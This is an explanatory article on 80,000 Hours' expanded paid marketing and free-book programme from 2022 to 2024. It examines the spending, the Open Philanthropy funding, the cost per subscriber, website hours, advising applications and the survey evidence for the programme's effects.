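# 80,000 Hours' paid marketing and book giveaway, 2022–2024, and its reported results

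## Why 80,000 Hours began paying to reach people

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives free career advice to people who want to work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems, above all the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its name refers to the number of hours in a typical career. It started in 2011 and grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. For a decade it spent little on finding readers. In 2022 it raised its marketing spending from about $120,000 a year to $2.65 million, mainly for mentions by YouTube channels and other creators, free books for newsletter subscribers, and online ads. In 2025 it kept giving away books, but according to its review of 2023 to mid-2025, its marketing team moved away from digital ads and YouTube sponsorships.

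When its marketing spending rose, 80,000 Hours ran four programmes: a website, a podcast, a job board and a one-on-one service (80,000 Hours, 2023). The one-on-one service centres on the advising call, a free career conversation with people whom staff choose from those who apply. The marketing team's job was to bring people to these programmes, mostly by drawing them to the website. The organisation hopes that a stranger will read an article, join the newsletter, return to read more, apply for a call and eventually change careers.

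Few visitors to 80,000 Hours' website go on to make a large career change. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) gives figures for September 2017, a typical month. The site had 162,640 visitors, of whom 3,042 spent at least five minutes on an article about a particular problem or career. About 6,700 people joined the newsletter, 225 applied for advice, and staff advised 41. Staff expected that month's work to lead to about eight large career changes within 18 months, or one for every 20,000 visitors.

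### Plan changes and why they are hard to count

80,000 Hours aims to produce what it calls plan changes, in which someone says they took a higher-impact career path that they might not have taken without the organisation. Staff rate each plan change. In 2017, switching graduate programmes or pledging to give away a tenth of one's income might earn a 0.1 or a 1, while entering one of the recommended careers earned a 10. By then staff had also begun to use ratings of 100 and 1,000, because they had come to think that a few people mattered far more than the rest. They estimated that donors would have paid about $56 million for all the plan changes on record. One person accounted for $20 million of that, and the top ten for 63%.

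Each rating depends on guesses about how likely the person was to make the change anyway and how much more good the new career does, as 80,000 Hours described in its review for 2018. The first guess could reduce a case's value by 80% or more, or by 20% or less. Brenton Mayer, who had run impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours, wrote in 2023 that the best measure he had built took hundreds of hours to compile and had "fairly low inter-rater reliability". Colleagues often judged the same case differently, and so did the same person at different times. Most of the evidence came from staff questioning the people concerned, who may have wanted to please the staff.

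Another problem is the delay between someone's first contact with the site and a large plan change, which averages about two years. At that pace, someone who first heard of 80,000 Hours from an ad in the summer of 2022 would appear in the figures in 2024.

### The 2017 trial and other early attempts

80,000 Hours had considered paid marketing before 2022. In 2016 it told potential donors that paid marketing could reach most of its target audience, altruistic graduates of top universities, for about £60,000 a year. It hired a head of growth that August, added 56,173 newsletter subscribers between January and November, and planned to scale up its marketing in 2017 (80,000 Hours, 2016).

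Staff then decided that the bottleneck was getting existing readers into specific careers, and the head of growth left. They still ran one test of paid ads in 2017. 80,000 Hours reported that December that it had spent $11,000 on Facebook ads aimed at people in their twenties who were studying at top universities or had graduated from them. After six months the ads had brought in about 3,500 subscribers at an average of $3 each, rising to about $5 for the last ones. Thirteen of these people had applied for advice, three had made small plan changes, and staff had marked eight as possible larger ones. The staff's best guess was that, including their other costs, each plan change (weighted by its rating) would cost between $400 and $6,000 through ads, compared with less than $500 for the organisation as a whole. They called the method "probably not especially attractive" and did not expand it.

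In an EA Forum post in early 2023, Bella Forristal, head of marketing at 80,000 Hours, argued for advertising by citing "small-scale social media ads" from 2017, almost certainly the ones in this trial. Eighteen months after the ads ran, 70 people who had first heard of the organisation through them said that engaging with it had changed their career plans. At least one had switched to a career that the staff were especially excited about.

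If the two accounts describe the same trial, the 70 people are 2% of the subscribers, and advertising cost about $157 for each of them. That is cheap, but the question was only whether plans had changed "in any way", a much lower bar than a plan change rated 10. The trial also had no comparison group. People in their twenties often rethink their careers, and students at top universities are the most likely to hear of 80,000 Hours from a friend or a campus group. The trial makes it credible that ads can reach people who later give the organisation some of the credit for a new plan, but it doesn't show how many of the 70 would have done so without an ad. One outstanding switch is also too few to estimate a rate from, which is a problem because most of the estimated value lies in outstanding switches.

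More readers would have been of limited use at the time. 80,000 Hours recorded that 3,800 people signed up to its waiting list for advice in 2018 and 217 received advice. By late 2020 its leaders were more confident that the programmes worked and wanted to expand them, and they moved a staff member into a new post as head of growth-marketing (80,000 Hours, 2021). That did not work out, and the person left the role. In mid-2021 the organisation decided to hire someone to do outreach full time. It hired Forristal, who started in mid-January 2022 and spent her first months on small pilots. By May the pilots had put the newsletter on course to add subscribers at four times the previous yearly rate, and 80,000 Hours decided to put in more staff and much more money.

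### The case for spending more

Forristal's post gives the reasons. 80,000 Hours believed that it had moved people into valuable careers at a low cost, and more people had discovered effective altruism through it than through any other single source. The articles, podcast and job board already existed, so it made sense to show them to more people. Marketers could also see fairly quickly whether an ad was producing sign-ups, and change course if it was not. An advertising budget can also grow a great deal without much extra staff time, which mattered because 80,000 Hours had tried to add 2.5 staff positions in 2020 and had added about one.

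The good record, however, came from readers who had arrived by other routes. Arden Koehler, who led the 80,000 Hours website, wrote that before 2022 almost all the time people spent on the site came from unpaid traffic, word of mouth and the organisation's own social media posts. Most of the people who made plan changes in 2017 had first heard of 80,000 Hours through the EA community. Google donated search ads in those years, with a face value of up to $40,000 a month, but search ads appear to people who are already looking for something. People who search for how to do good with a career have started to reconsider theirs, while most people who hear a sponsor's message in the middle of a science video have not, so there is little reason to expect the viewers to change career at the same rate.

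Forristal accepted this, writing that the people her marketing had found scored lower on almost every measure of inclination, 80,000 Hours' term for how likely a new reader is to eventually change career to work on a pressing problem. She argued that the marketing also reached enough highly inclined people, and that the internal estimates of its value still looked good after accounting for the drop. She gave the conclusion of those estimates without the figures, so outsiders could not check how large a drop they included.

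Past growth had not clearly shown that a larger audience led to more plan changes either. Web traffic rose 80% in 2017, yet the number of people reporting small plan changes from the online career guide stayed flat. Staff explained that the new visitors were not reaching the pages that prompt such changes. In 2020, 80,000 Hours guessed that 2017 had been an unusually good year for plan changes overall because its audience had grown so fast from 2015 on, giving "a one-off boost from low-hanging fruit". If that guess was right, reaching new people can lead to plan changes, but those who are easiest to persuade respond first, and many of them had already done so by 2022.

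The saving in staff time is also limited, because ads need few staff but the later steps need many more. In 2018, 80,000 Hours found that its most promising readers almost always needed some personal contact before they made a large change. The one-on-one team had grown since then and made three times as many calls in 2022 as in 2020, so there was more room for new applicants than in 2018. Still, every extra call took an adviser's time, which the price of an ad does not include.

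### Newsletter sign-ups as the target

Since careers take two years to change, the marketers needed something they could count sooner, and they mostly chose newsletter sign-ups. Subscribers get the advice repeatedly by email, which should hold their attention better than a single visit to the website. 80,000 Hours had also found that subscribers spent about twice as much recorded time on the website as other people. And sign-ups are easy to measure, so staff could compare one ad or YouTube channel with another.

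A reader of Forristal's post objected that people who already spend a lot of time on the site might go on to subscribe, in which case the figure would not show that subscribing makes anyone keener. Forristal agreed that this was possible, and thought it would be strange if it explained none of the effect, since people have to visit the site to sign up. But she pointed to the big jumps in traffic to any page that the newsletter links to. Those jumps are good evidence that the emails bring people back, though they do not show how much of the doubled reading time the emails cause. They also come from the list as a whole, and people who subscribe for a free book may lack the interest shown by those who subscribe after an hour of reading, even though both count equally as sign-ups.

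### The money and the survey behind it

In August 2022, 80,000 Hours advertised for a second marketer who could help it grow its readership to 5 to 10 times its size (80,000 Hours, 2022). Over three years, this person might spend more than $5 million, bring in tens or hundreds of thousands of subscribers, and so lead hundreds or thousands of people into careers with more impact. The organisation saw plenty of room to grow because it estimated that about 90% of US college graduates had never heard of effective altruism and only 0.5% of students at top colleges were highly engaged in it.

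Those targets imply about one career change for every hundred subscribers, which nobody could yet check. The 2017 trial had produced two per hundred, but it used the looser question. The same advertisement mentions more than 3,000 people who had "significantly changed their career plans" because of 80,000 Hours. The organisation's tally had already passed 3,200 by late 2017, and about half of those cases had the lowest rating, 0.1.

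Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2022)* (2022) records a $3 million grant in June 2022 for marketing and advertising, as part of its work to grow the community of people trying to reduce global catastrophic risks. The entry sets no target for readers or career changes. Forristal had been in her job for five months by then, so there were sign-ups to cite as evidence but hardly any career changes.

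An Open Philanthropy employee who works on such grants argued for the spending in a comment under the job advertisement. The employee wrote that good marketing could greatly increase the number of people 80,000 Hours reached, and that one digital marketer could use a lot of funding effectively. The employee relied on a survey Open Philanthropy had run between September and November 2020 as evidence that reaching more people was worth the money.

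The survey covered people doing or considering longtermist work, meaning work chosen for its effects on the far future, such as reducing the risks from AI or pandemics. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people whose careers it and its advisers thought especially promising, and 217 answered a questionnaire that took two or three hours. Open Philanthropy also weighted the answers by its guess at how much good each career would do. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose listed 80,000 Hours among the seven influences that had helped these people most across several measures, alongside local and university EA groups and the writings of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer.

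This is better evidence about the organisation's past than a raw count of plan changes. It comes from outside 80,000 Hours, nearly everyone replied, and it focuses on the few people thought to account for most of the value. It was not fully independent, since leaders of 80,000 Hours and other organisations in the questionnaire commented on its design, and some of the advisers who suggested respondents worked at such organisations. It also mainly covers successes. As Rose pointed out, anyone put off these ideas altogether would not have been in the sample, and a campaign that shows ads to millions of strangers has more chances to put people off than a website people find themselves.

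Most of the influences respondents described fell between 2015 and 2018, when 80,000 Hours did little paid advertising beyond its $11,000 trial. Open Philanthropy also looked at how people had first come across EA and related ideas. Of those who had done so through the 80,000 Hours website, four recalled searching Google for something about careers with impact, and two had followed a friend's recommendation. Many of the others did not say or could not remember how they had found it.

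## The first year: what $2.65 million bought in 2022

Free books took the largest share of the 2022 marketing money. Forristal (2023), in *80,000 Hours has been putting much more resources into growing our audience*, itemised most of it:

| Item | Spending in 2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Books for newsletter subscribers | $1.04 million | 39% |
| Sponsorships | $910,000 | 34% |
| Paid ads | $338,000 | 13% |
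| Not itemised | about $362,000 | 14% |

Some of the money in the last line probably went to promoting The 80,000 Hours Podcast in listening apps such as Castro and Podcast Addict. Forristal mentions this promotion but does not give its cost, and she does not say whether the total includes salaries.

80,000 Hours ran paid ads on Facebook, Instagram, Google search and YouTube. It aimed most of them at students and graduates of top English-speaking universities, whom it believed its advice had helped most, but some went to a much broader audience. Staff could choose which YouTube channels, podcasts and newsletters to sponsor, but could not target individuals within their audiences. Sponsorships were the biggest source of growth, and a single one brought in around 18,000 subscribers, more than half the number gained in all of 2021. Much of the most successful outreach reached heavily male audiences,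 such as those of science and technology channels.

The book giveaway overlapped with the other channels, since an ad could offer the book as the reason to sign up. 80,000 Hours also promoted the giveaway for free. In *Three minute action to help 80,000 Hours grow*, Forristal (2022) asked EA Forum readers to send the offer to friends, ideally ambitious people aged 18 to 25 who wanted to do good with their careers.

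### Sign-ups and their cost

About 167,000 people joined the newsletter in 2022, up from 30,000 in 2021. The whole budget works out to about $16 per sign-up. If 30,000 people would have joined anyway, each additional subscriber cost about $19. Even that may be too low, because 80,000 Hours redesigned parts of its website in late 2021 to get more visitors to subscribe, which may explain some of the increase. Subscribers in the 2017 trial cost about $3 to $5 each, without free books.

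Many people also left the list. 80,000 Hours had 170,725 subscribers at the end of 2021 and 279,037 a year later, a rise of about 108,000. Given the number who joined, about 59,000 addresses must have dropped off during 2022, compared with about 39,000 in 2021. Benjamin Todd, then the chief executive, had predicted in a comment on Forristal's forum request that people who only wanted the book would unsubscribe early. The figures fit that prediction, but most of the new subscribers were still on the list at the end of the year. The marketing cost about $24 per net new subscriber.

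Forristal also reported 1.98 million website visitors in the last quarter of 2022, more than in any earlier quarter. This figure may be a mistake. 80,000 Hours later counted 4.59 million visits in the whole year, so at least 43% of them would have had to fall in that quarter. The 1.98 million may instead be the number of unique visitors for the year. Forristal was confident from internal data that the marketing had caused the record. The other possible cause was press coverage of EA, which increased around the time the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November. 80,000 Hours had held up FTX's founder as a good example.

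These averages do not show which channels were worth the money. A reader asked for results by channel to help other organisations plan, but Forristal had no plans to publish them. She doubted that they would apply elsewhere, since the performance of ads within one channel could vary by "up to a couple orders of magnitude", or about a hundredfold. She offered to talk privately to people with a specific project in mind. Such wide variation is a reason not to expect the same averages elsewhere, but it also makes the missing figures more important. If a few placements brought in most of the subscribers, spending more would work as well only if staff could find more placements like them.

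The value of a subscriber is harder to estimate than the cost. In February 2022, Forristal wrote that about 1 in 300 newsletter subscribers had made a plan change that 80,000 Hours considered significant, and about 1 in 10,000 had made one that might be among the most valuable. At those rates, the 167,000 new subscribers would make about 560 significant changes, at a marketing cost of roughly $4,800 each, and about 17 of the rarer kind, at roughly $160,000 each. Todd pointed out that the rates counted only changes made so far, so they are too low as a forecast. He added that they were correlations, and that the organisation was unsure how much of the effect the newsletter caused. The new subscribers were also less inclined to change career than earlier ones, so the estimated number of changes is more likely to be too high than too low.

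### The books

80,000 Hours first reported sending 46,000 books in 2022 and later put the number at 45,026. Either count gives about $23 a book. At most 27% of the year's new subscribers received a book.

Readers could choose between three books. *Doing Good Better*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, introduces effective altruism. *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, is about the greatest threats to humanity's future. The third was 80,000 Hours' career guide, which accounted for more than half of the orders.

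That guide dated from late 2016. The organisation had stopped updating the web version in 2019 and marked it as out of date, but still posted more than 20,000 copies of the guide in 2022. The 2022 user survey gave some support for sending it. From the survey, 80,000 Hours identified people who had taken a different job or course, with at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without the organisation. Among those who had discovered the organisation in 2021 or 2022, more than a quarter named the old guide as an influence.

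Madhav Malhotra, a reader of Forristal's post, was surprised that the books cost more than the ads and asked why they had to be on paper. Forristal replied that the books were more than an incentive to sign up, and that most of their value probably came from people in the target audience reading them. She might have wanted to give them away even without the connection to 80,000 Hours. The organisation already offered its own book as an ebook. For the other two, an ebook would have cost a quarter to a half as much as a posted copy. But she thought people were much more likely to read a book that arrived in the post. She recalled older data, which she could not find again, in which the vast majority of people given a code for an ebook never redeemed it.

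At those prices, a paper copy of MacAskill's or Ord's book has to be two to four times as likely to be read as an ebook to match its cost per reader. That seems plausible if most people ignore ebook codes, but 80,000 Hours could have checked by offering some subscribers paper copies and others ebooks.

80,000 Hours had a survey of people who had received a book. Of those who answered, 89% said they had read at least some of it and 38% all of it. Forristal warned that both figures needed adjusting down, because people who read a book are more likely to answer questions about it and may overstate how much they read. She had not finished the analysis and did not say how many people had replied. She roughly estimated that the books were about as cost-effective as the rest of the marketing.

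In a New Zealand giveaway that began in September 2016, Whittington, Low and Allis sent out 250 copies of *Doing Good Better* and emailed each recipient an anonymous survey about two months later. They received 80 usable replies. Of the 78 people who answered the question about reading, 54% had finished the book and another 29% had read part of it. The share who had read at least some of it, 83%, is close to 80,000 Hours' 89%, but a much larger share of the New Zealand respondents had finished the book.

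That is what one would expect from how the New Zealand group found its readers. It gave away many copies through its members' contacts and at conferences, and tried to make clear that it expected people to read the book and fill in the survey. The group took about eight months to give away 250 copies, while 80,000 Hours sent that many every two days, mostly to people it had never met. If none of the New Zealanders who ignored the survey finished the book, then 17% of recipients finished it. Calculating the same lower limit for 80,000 Hours would require knowing how many recipients it asked and how many answered.

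In the New Zealand survey, 16 of 65 people said the book had made them reconsider their careers, though that falls well short of changing them. Whittington and colleagues acknowledged that some recipients might have come across the same ideas anyway, and 13 of the 73 people who answered a separate question said they already considered themselves effective altruists before the book arrived.

Free offers also attract people who mainly want something free. Someone who was "not sure on the books" posted the giveaway on OzBargain, an Australian bargain site, under the title *Choice of 1 Free Book (from a Selection of 3)*. But at least one commenter there seemed interested in the subject and planned to move into social enterprise. 80,000 Hours says in its current terms that it tries not to fulfil orders that seem to come from "freebie" sites. It has also paused the offer when orders far exceeded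 expectations, and once left some orders unfilled.

80,000 Hours does not appear to have published the full survey analysis. In March 2023, Forristal wrote that the survey suggested at least tens of thousands of hours of reading, and possibly more than 100,000. In 2025, 80,000 Hours put total engagement for 2022 at 445,955 hours, including time spent on books. Without the website and podcast, that leaves about 51,000 hours for books, videos and audio articles together, or at most 1.1 hours for each book sent. If 38% of recipients had finished a book that takes even four hours, the average would be at least 1.5 hours. Some of the gap arises because people who ordered late in the year would have read their books in 2023. For the rest, the organisation seems to have discounted the survey answers heavily.

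### The dispute over website hours

Time spent on the website grew much less than the newsletter did. When 80,000 Hours published its review of 2021 and 2022, Cillian Crosson, a reader, pointed out that website hours had risen 38% in 2022 after falling 20% in 2021. That left them only about 10% higher than in 2020. The marketing budget, excluding books, had grown more than tenfold, and Crosson asked why it had not produced more.

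The comparison is difficult partly because marketing had brought in very little of the site's traffic. Koehler replied that the hours due to marketing had grown many times over, from a very low base. If marketing had brought in 2% of the hours in 2021, multiplying its contribution by twenty would raise the total by 38%. The cost per extra hour is a fairer test, and it looks high at about $49, based on a gain of about 33,000 hours over 2021 and a marketing budget of $1.61 million, excluding books.

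Forristal's main answer was that 80,000 Hours spent most of the money in the second half of the year, after her pilots. That fits with Open Philanthropy's $3 million grant, which came in June. Website hours in the second half of the year fell 6% from 2020 to 2021, then rose 59% in 2022, to 50% above their 2020 level.

She also said that 2020 was unusual because people were at home and an 80,000 Hours article about Covid went viral early in the pandemic. Her half-year figures support this, since they imply that more than three-quarters of the drop between 2020 and 2021 happened in the first half of the year. But comparing second halves already leaves out the early spike, so correcting for late spending also largely corrects for Covid. Together, the two corrections change the rise from 10% to 50%, and they cannot explain anything beyond that.

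The year 2021, by contrast, may be too low a baseline. Koehler wrote that the web team had lost senior staff and published less than usual, and that readers had drifted away from the old career guide after 2019. Some of the 38% rise may therefore have been a recovery that would have happened without marketing. But Forristal said that reading time tends to fall by default as articles age and search engines rank them lower. If so, marketing had to make up for that loss before the total could rise.

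Counting the books makes a larger difference, because even on the lower, later estimate they could have added up to 51,000 hours, more than the website's whole gain. This is a good answer to the complaint that $2.65 million bought little reading, but it does not strengthen the case for the ads and sponsorships, which cost $1.25 million and were meant to bring people to the site.

For those, the most important of Forristal's explanations is that people who arrived through marketing were less interested in the advice, which she thought was "probably a pretty big factor". If the extra hours all came from the 137,000 extra subscribers, they averaged about 14 minutes each on the site that year, about enough to read one article. That is not much, even considering that many had only just joined and that Forristal had been trying to reach new people, with almost no effort spent on getting existing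 readers to read more.

### Early signs of inclination

The lower inclination scores Forristal reported came from comparing people who arrived through marketing with control groups who had found 80,000 Hours in other ways. She did not publish the measures. She said she had already come across several people from the marketing who seemed likely to move to a more valuable career. She found them at EA conferences, in interviews and through the annual user survey, but did not have their permission to describe them.

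Applications for advising calls offer a rough check on Forristal's account, in which the marketing found more interested people along with a much larger number who were not very interested. 80,000 Hours received 2,193 applications in 2021 and 5,663 in 2022. Newsletter sign-ups grew more than twice as fast, so applications per hundred new subscribers fell from about seven to three. This fits Forristal's account, but the ratio is a weak measure because many of the people who joined late in 2022 had not had time to apply, and the organisation had also changed its website to encourage applications.

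Less than two weeks after Forristal's post appeared, Brenton Mayer, by then the interim chief executive, was less positive about the spending, writing that marketing seemed "significantly less cost effective per dollar" than the organisation's other work, though not necessarily per staff member. The two views are compatible. Forristal was the only marketer for most of 2022, but her programme accounted for about 40% of 80,000 Hours' spending, so marketing could be a good use of one person's time and still achieve less per donated dollar than the podcast or the advising calls.

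### The harms Forristal foresaw

Forristal listed four ways the marketing might do damage. When Peter Wildeford, a reader, asked how she would monitor them, she described things she had done and things she might do, and asked readers not to treat them as commitments.

Her first worry was that the EA community might grow so fast that it lost what made it distinctive or left newcomers demoralised because they had nothing useful to do. But she guessed that without such outreach it would grow far too slowly. She planned to monitor this through the views of people who build EA groups, data on the movement's growth, and interviews with users.

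Ads could also annoy people. Advertisers can limit how often someone sees an ad on each platform, but not across all platforms. Forristal had surveyed people about some ads that ran very often, but did not trust the results because the sample was small and biased. Her team also read comments on the ads and discussion on social media, though she admitted that people who are annoyed enough to leave rarely explain why.

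A related risk was that a clumsy first encounter would put someone off ideas that a better presentation could have persuaded them of later. To monitor this, she relied on 80,000 Hours' usual feedback from expert readers, surveys, interviews and website forms. Most of these reach people who are still engaged, so they are poorly suited to finding people who were put off and left.

Finally, the marketing could make the community more uniform, because the audiences most likely to subscribe resembled the people already in it. Staff considered the diversity of a creator's audience when choosing sponsorships, but had not prioritized it over the number of new people they could reach. The annual user survey and a separate survey of the EA community would show changes in demographics. Forristal was also concerned about ideological uniformity, but gave no way to measure it.

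## 2023 and 2024: more spending and the reported numbers

80,000 Hours planned to double its marketing spending in 2023, budgeting $5.62 million. It spent $2.84 million, 7% more than in 2022, according to its *Financial accounts* (2024). In 2024 it spent $2.83 million of a planned $3.28 million, according to its *Financial accounts* (2025). The organisation as a whole also underspent in 2023, using $9.06 million of a planned $14.51 million. It had an interim chief executive all that year, and later wrote that such arrangements had made ambitious long-term plans harder.

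Spending on ads and sponsorships grew from $1.25 million in 2022 to an average of about $1.9 million a year over the two and a half years to mid-2025, when it totaled $4.8 million. The number of free books fell from about 45,000 in 2023 to 32,000 in 2024.

Open Philanthropy paid for nearly all of the marketing. After its $3 million grant of June 2022, it recommended $2.492 million in April 2023, according to *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2023)* (2023) by Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.4 million that October. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)* (2025) lists a fourth grant, of $2.7 million, in February 2025, months before 80,000 Hours decided to cut its ads. The four grants total $10.6 million, and the first three equal about 95% of what 80,000 Hours spent on marketing from 2022 to 2024. The public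 entries do not mention what the earlier grants had achieved.

80,000 Hours published most of the figures below in its 2025 review. The rows for minutes per visit and calls per 100 applications come from dividing one figure by another.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books given away | – | – | 45,026 | 45,459 | 32,312 |
| Newsletter subscribers at year end | 179,337 | 170,725 | 279,037 | 428,532 | 562,535 |
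| Website visits (millions) | 3.45 | 2.84 | 4.59 | 6.00 | 6.61 |
| Hours spent on the website | 108,737 | 86,822 | 119,649 | 153,164 | 157,239 |
| Minutes per visit | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Advising applications | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Calls per 100 applications | 31 | 38 | 25 | 19 | 14 |

### Subscribers and website visits

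The newsletter list doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. Marketing cost about $24 per net new subscriber in 2022, $19 in 2023 and $21 in 2024, so 80,000 Hours does not seem to have been running out of people willing to sign up.

Marketing was not the only cause of the growth in 2023. 80,000 Hours also released a new edition of its career guide that year. Newsletter sign-ups in the first month were 212% higher than in the month before, and over the first six months people spent about 30% more time on the website each week. If those six months all fell in 2023, the extra time comes to about 20,000 hours, or 60% of the site's gain that year. Marketing may still have caused some of that extra time, since the ads kept running and now offered a more up-to-date book.

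Visits grew faster than reading time. The average visit lasted 1.8 minutes in 2021 and 1.4 minutes in 2024, and two-thirds of that fall came in 2022, when 80,000 Hours began advertising on a large scale. One would expect this if the ads brought in less interested people, but it is not proof, because a subscriber who clicks on one link in every newsletter makes many short visits and may read more in a year than someone who comes once and stays for ten minutes. Such frequent short visits are a less convincing explanation for the small rise in total reading time in 2024. The list gained 134,000 subscribers and the site had 614,000 more visits than in 2023, but people spent only 4,075 more hours there, or 24 seconds for each additional visit.

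The website figures are also estimates. 80,000 Hours changed its cookie banner in 2023, which affected its measurements of growth, so it adjusted the figures to compensate. It describes the numbers in the 2025 review as its current best guesses. An error in the adjustment could distort comparisons between 2022 and later years, but it could not explain the 2022 drop in time per visit.

There is good evidence that marketing brought in much of the traffic. In the second half of 2025, 80,000 Hours scaled back its marketing for newsletter sign-ups. Website visits fell and the newsletter list grew more slowly. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* attributes both changes mainly to the cutback.

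### More applicants, but few more calls

Applications for advising calls rose from 2,193 in 2021 to 9,444 in 2024, or from 1.3 to 1.7 for every 100 newsletter subscribers. This is some evidence that marketing did not mostly fill the list with people who had no interest in changing career. But 80,000 Hours had also redesigned its website to encourage applications, and public interest in AI rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so the rate might have risen even if the subscribers had become less promising.

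The number of calls barely changed after 2022. It peaked at 1,507 in 2023, then fell to 1,317. For every 100 applications there were 38 calls in 2021 and 14 in 2024.

Those ratios are not acceptance rates. In 2021 there were 38 calls per 100 applications, but advisers spoke to about half of the people who applied, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022). Some people may have applied more than once, and some who applied in December would have had their call in January. Advisers also often sent resources to people they did not speak to, or connected them with someone else. Still, differences in counting are unlikely to explain a fall of almost two-thirds in the ratio.

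A smaller share of the applicants may have been suitable, which would fit Forristal's finding of lower inclination among people who came through marketing. But limited adviser time would have lowered the ratio of calls to applications even if the applicants had been just as good, because each additional application lowers the ratio when the number of calls is roughly fixed. 80,000 Hours called staffing the main bottleneck on its advising service. In 2023 a manager left the team, and the staff focused more on the quality of calls and on recommending candidates to employers than on increasing the number of calls.

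80,000 Hours also raised its bar for accepting applicants, which it said reduced calls by about 20%. Even if the higher bar applied throughout 2024, there would have been only about 1,650 calls that year without it, or 17 per 100 applications. The higher bar therefore explains little of the fall, and the shortage of advisers was one reason for raising it.

How useful the marketing was to the advising service depends on which of these explanations matters most. If most of the new applicants were unsuitable, the ads mainly gave staff more applications to read. If many were suitable but no advisers were free to talk to them, some of the advertising money might have done more good paying for advisers. A larger pool can also help without any more calls, because advisers can choose stronger candidates. 80,000 Hours did not include the data needed to test this in its review, namely how many calls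 went to people who had come through marketing and how those people compared with the rest. It did report that the average usefulness rating of the calls stayed between 5.9 and 6.0 out of 7 from 2020 to 2024. The calls seem to have remained about as helpful, but these ratings are a poor guide to how promising the people advised were.

### The questions of December 2023

In December 2023, 80,000 Hours asked for $1.2 million in donations. The request excluded marketing, which was already funded, but readers still asked about the results of the organisation's growth. One pointed out that staff numbers had risen by about 35% that year, while only one of its main metrics, clicks on job vacancies, had changed much. Another mentioned the marketing push and cited the review of 2021 and 2022, in which 80,000 Hours had written that it seemed to be "hitting diminishing returns" in encouraging more people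 to apply for advising. 80,000 Hours had also guessed that returns were diminishing for each additional staff member.

The staff replied that they did not yet have complete data. They said changes in marketing spending had been the best predictor of changes in time spent on the website, and that this spending had not grown dramatically in 2023. They had also put more effort into content that people watch or read elsewhere, such as a video about AI, and estimated that time spent on it had grown notably more than time on the site. The chart in the fundraising post did not include this content. Some of the new staff worked on internal systems, which would not improve the metrics directly.

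The staff argued that a larger team could have much more total impact despite diminishing returns. That is true, since a tenth adviser can be worth hiring even if the first nine each added more, but it is harder to tell how quickly the returns diminish. When a reader asked for evidence, the staff answered that much of their data contained personal details or came from analyses they could not share. They also said they were investigating the value of spending more on marketing, which they would return to in their internal analysis of 2025.

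The full-year figures partly support the first reader. Advising calls rose by only 6% in 2023 and podcast listening by 11%, but applications rose by 40%, and time spent on the website rose by 28% in the figures that 80,000 Hours later published. This larger rise is also hard to reconcile with the staff's explanation, because marketing spending had grown by only 7%. The new career guide probably explains much of the difference. In 2024, with level spending and no new guide, time on the site rose by just 3%, which fits the staff's explanation better. This result suggests that steady marketing keeps reading time at a higher level but does not make it grow every year.

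### The 6.5-fold increase and the cost of an hour

When 80,000 Hours advertised for a new head of marketing in July 2024, it wrote in *Open position* (2024) that the hours people spent engaging with its content had grown 6.5 times since the marketing programme began in 2022. The 2025 review reported much smaller growth of 30% between 2022 and 2024, from 445,955 hours to 578,733.

The two figures probably count different things. The total in the review covers the website, podcast, videos, books and audio articles, but excludes most of the time that came from paid marketing. 80,000 Hours did not explain in the job advertisement what it counted or which year it started from. People spent about 283,000 hours on the website and podcast in 2021. If that was the starting figure, six and a half times as much would be 1.84 million hours, about 1.26 million more than the total for 2024. On those assumptions,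 paid marketing would have to supply about two-thirds of all the hours.

That would be possible if 80,000 Hours counted the time people spent watching its ads and sponsored messages. Its marketing reached hundreds of millions of people, and 20 seconds each from 230 million of them would be enough. But sitting through an ad shows much less interest than choosing to read an article for the same length of time, so the 6.5-fold increase does not show that people's interest in the advice grew 6.5-fold.

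The 30% figure is also not a good measure of the marketing. 80,000 Hours did not say whether the time excluded from the figure includes reading by people who first arrived through an ad. If it does, the figure omits some of the most valuable time the marketing produced. Three-quarters of the measured growth came from the podcast, and 80,000 Hours attributed the podcast's growth in 2024 to releasing interviews as videos.

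When 80,000 Hours (2025) posted a summary of the review on the EA Forum, a reader named Vasco Grilo divided the organisation's total costs by its engagement hours and got $14.90 an hour for 2022 and $18.00 for 2024. The accounts show that the 2024 costs of $10.38 million include the $2.83 million for marketing. Grilo's calculation therefore includes the marketing spending but leaves out most of the hours that came from it. It also includes the cost of the advising calls and the job board, but not the time people spend on them. For both reasons, it overstates the average cost of an hour of content, and it does not estimate the cost of an hour gained through marketing.

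Marketing spending does not explain why the cost per hour rose. The organisation's yearly costs rose by $3.72 million between 2022 and 2024, and marketing accounted for only about $180,000 of that. Staff numbers grew by 53% over the same period, which probably explains most of the rest. With marketing spending excluded, the cost per hour would have risen more steeply, from about $9 to $13.

The cost of an hour gained through marketing is the marketing budget divided by the extra hours it caused, including those that new readers spend in later years. Nobody outside 80,000 Hours can calculate this from the published figures. Dividing the 2024 budget by the 1.26 million hours that the job advertisement might imply would give about $2 an hour, compared with about $49 for each extra hour on the website in 2022. Most of the difference comes from which hours are counted.

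### Surveys of people who got involved

Surveys come closer to measuring what 80,000 Hours is trying to achieve. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, regularly surveys people in effective altruism. In Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, 58% of respondents chose 80,000 Hours as important for getting them involved, more than chose anything else. In the 2024 survey the share was 59%. That year, 34% named 80,000 Hours among the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact, second to personal connections.

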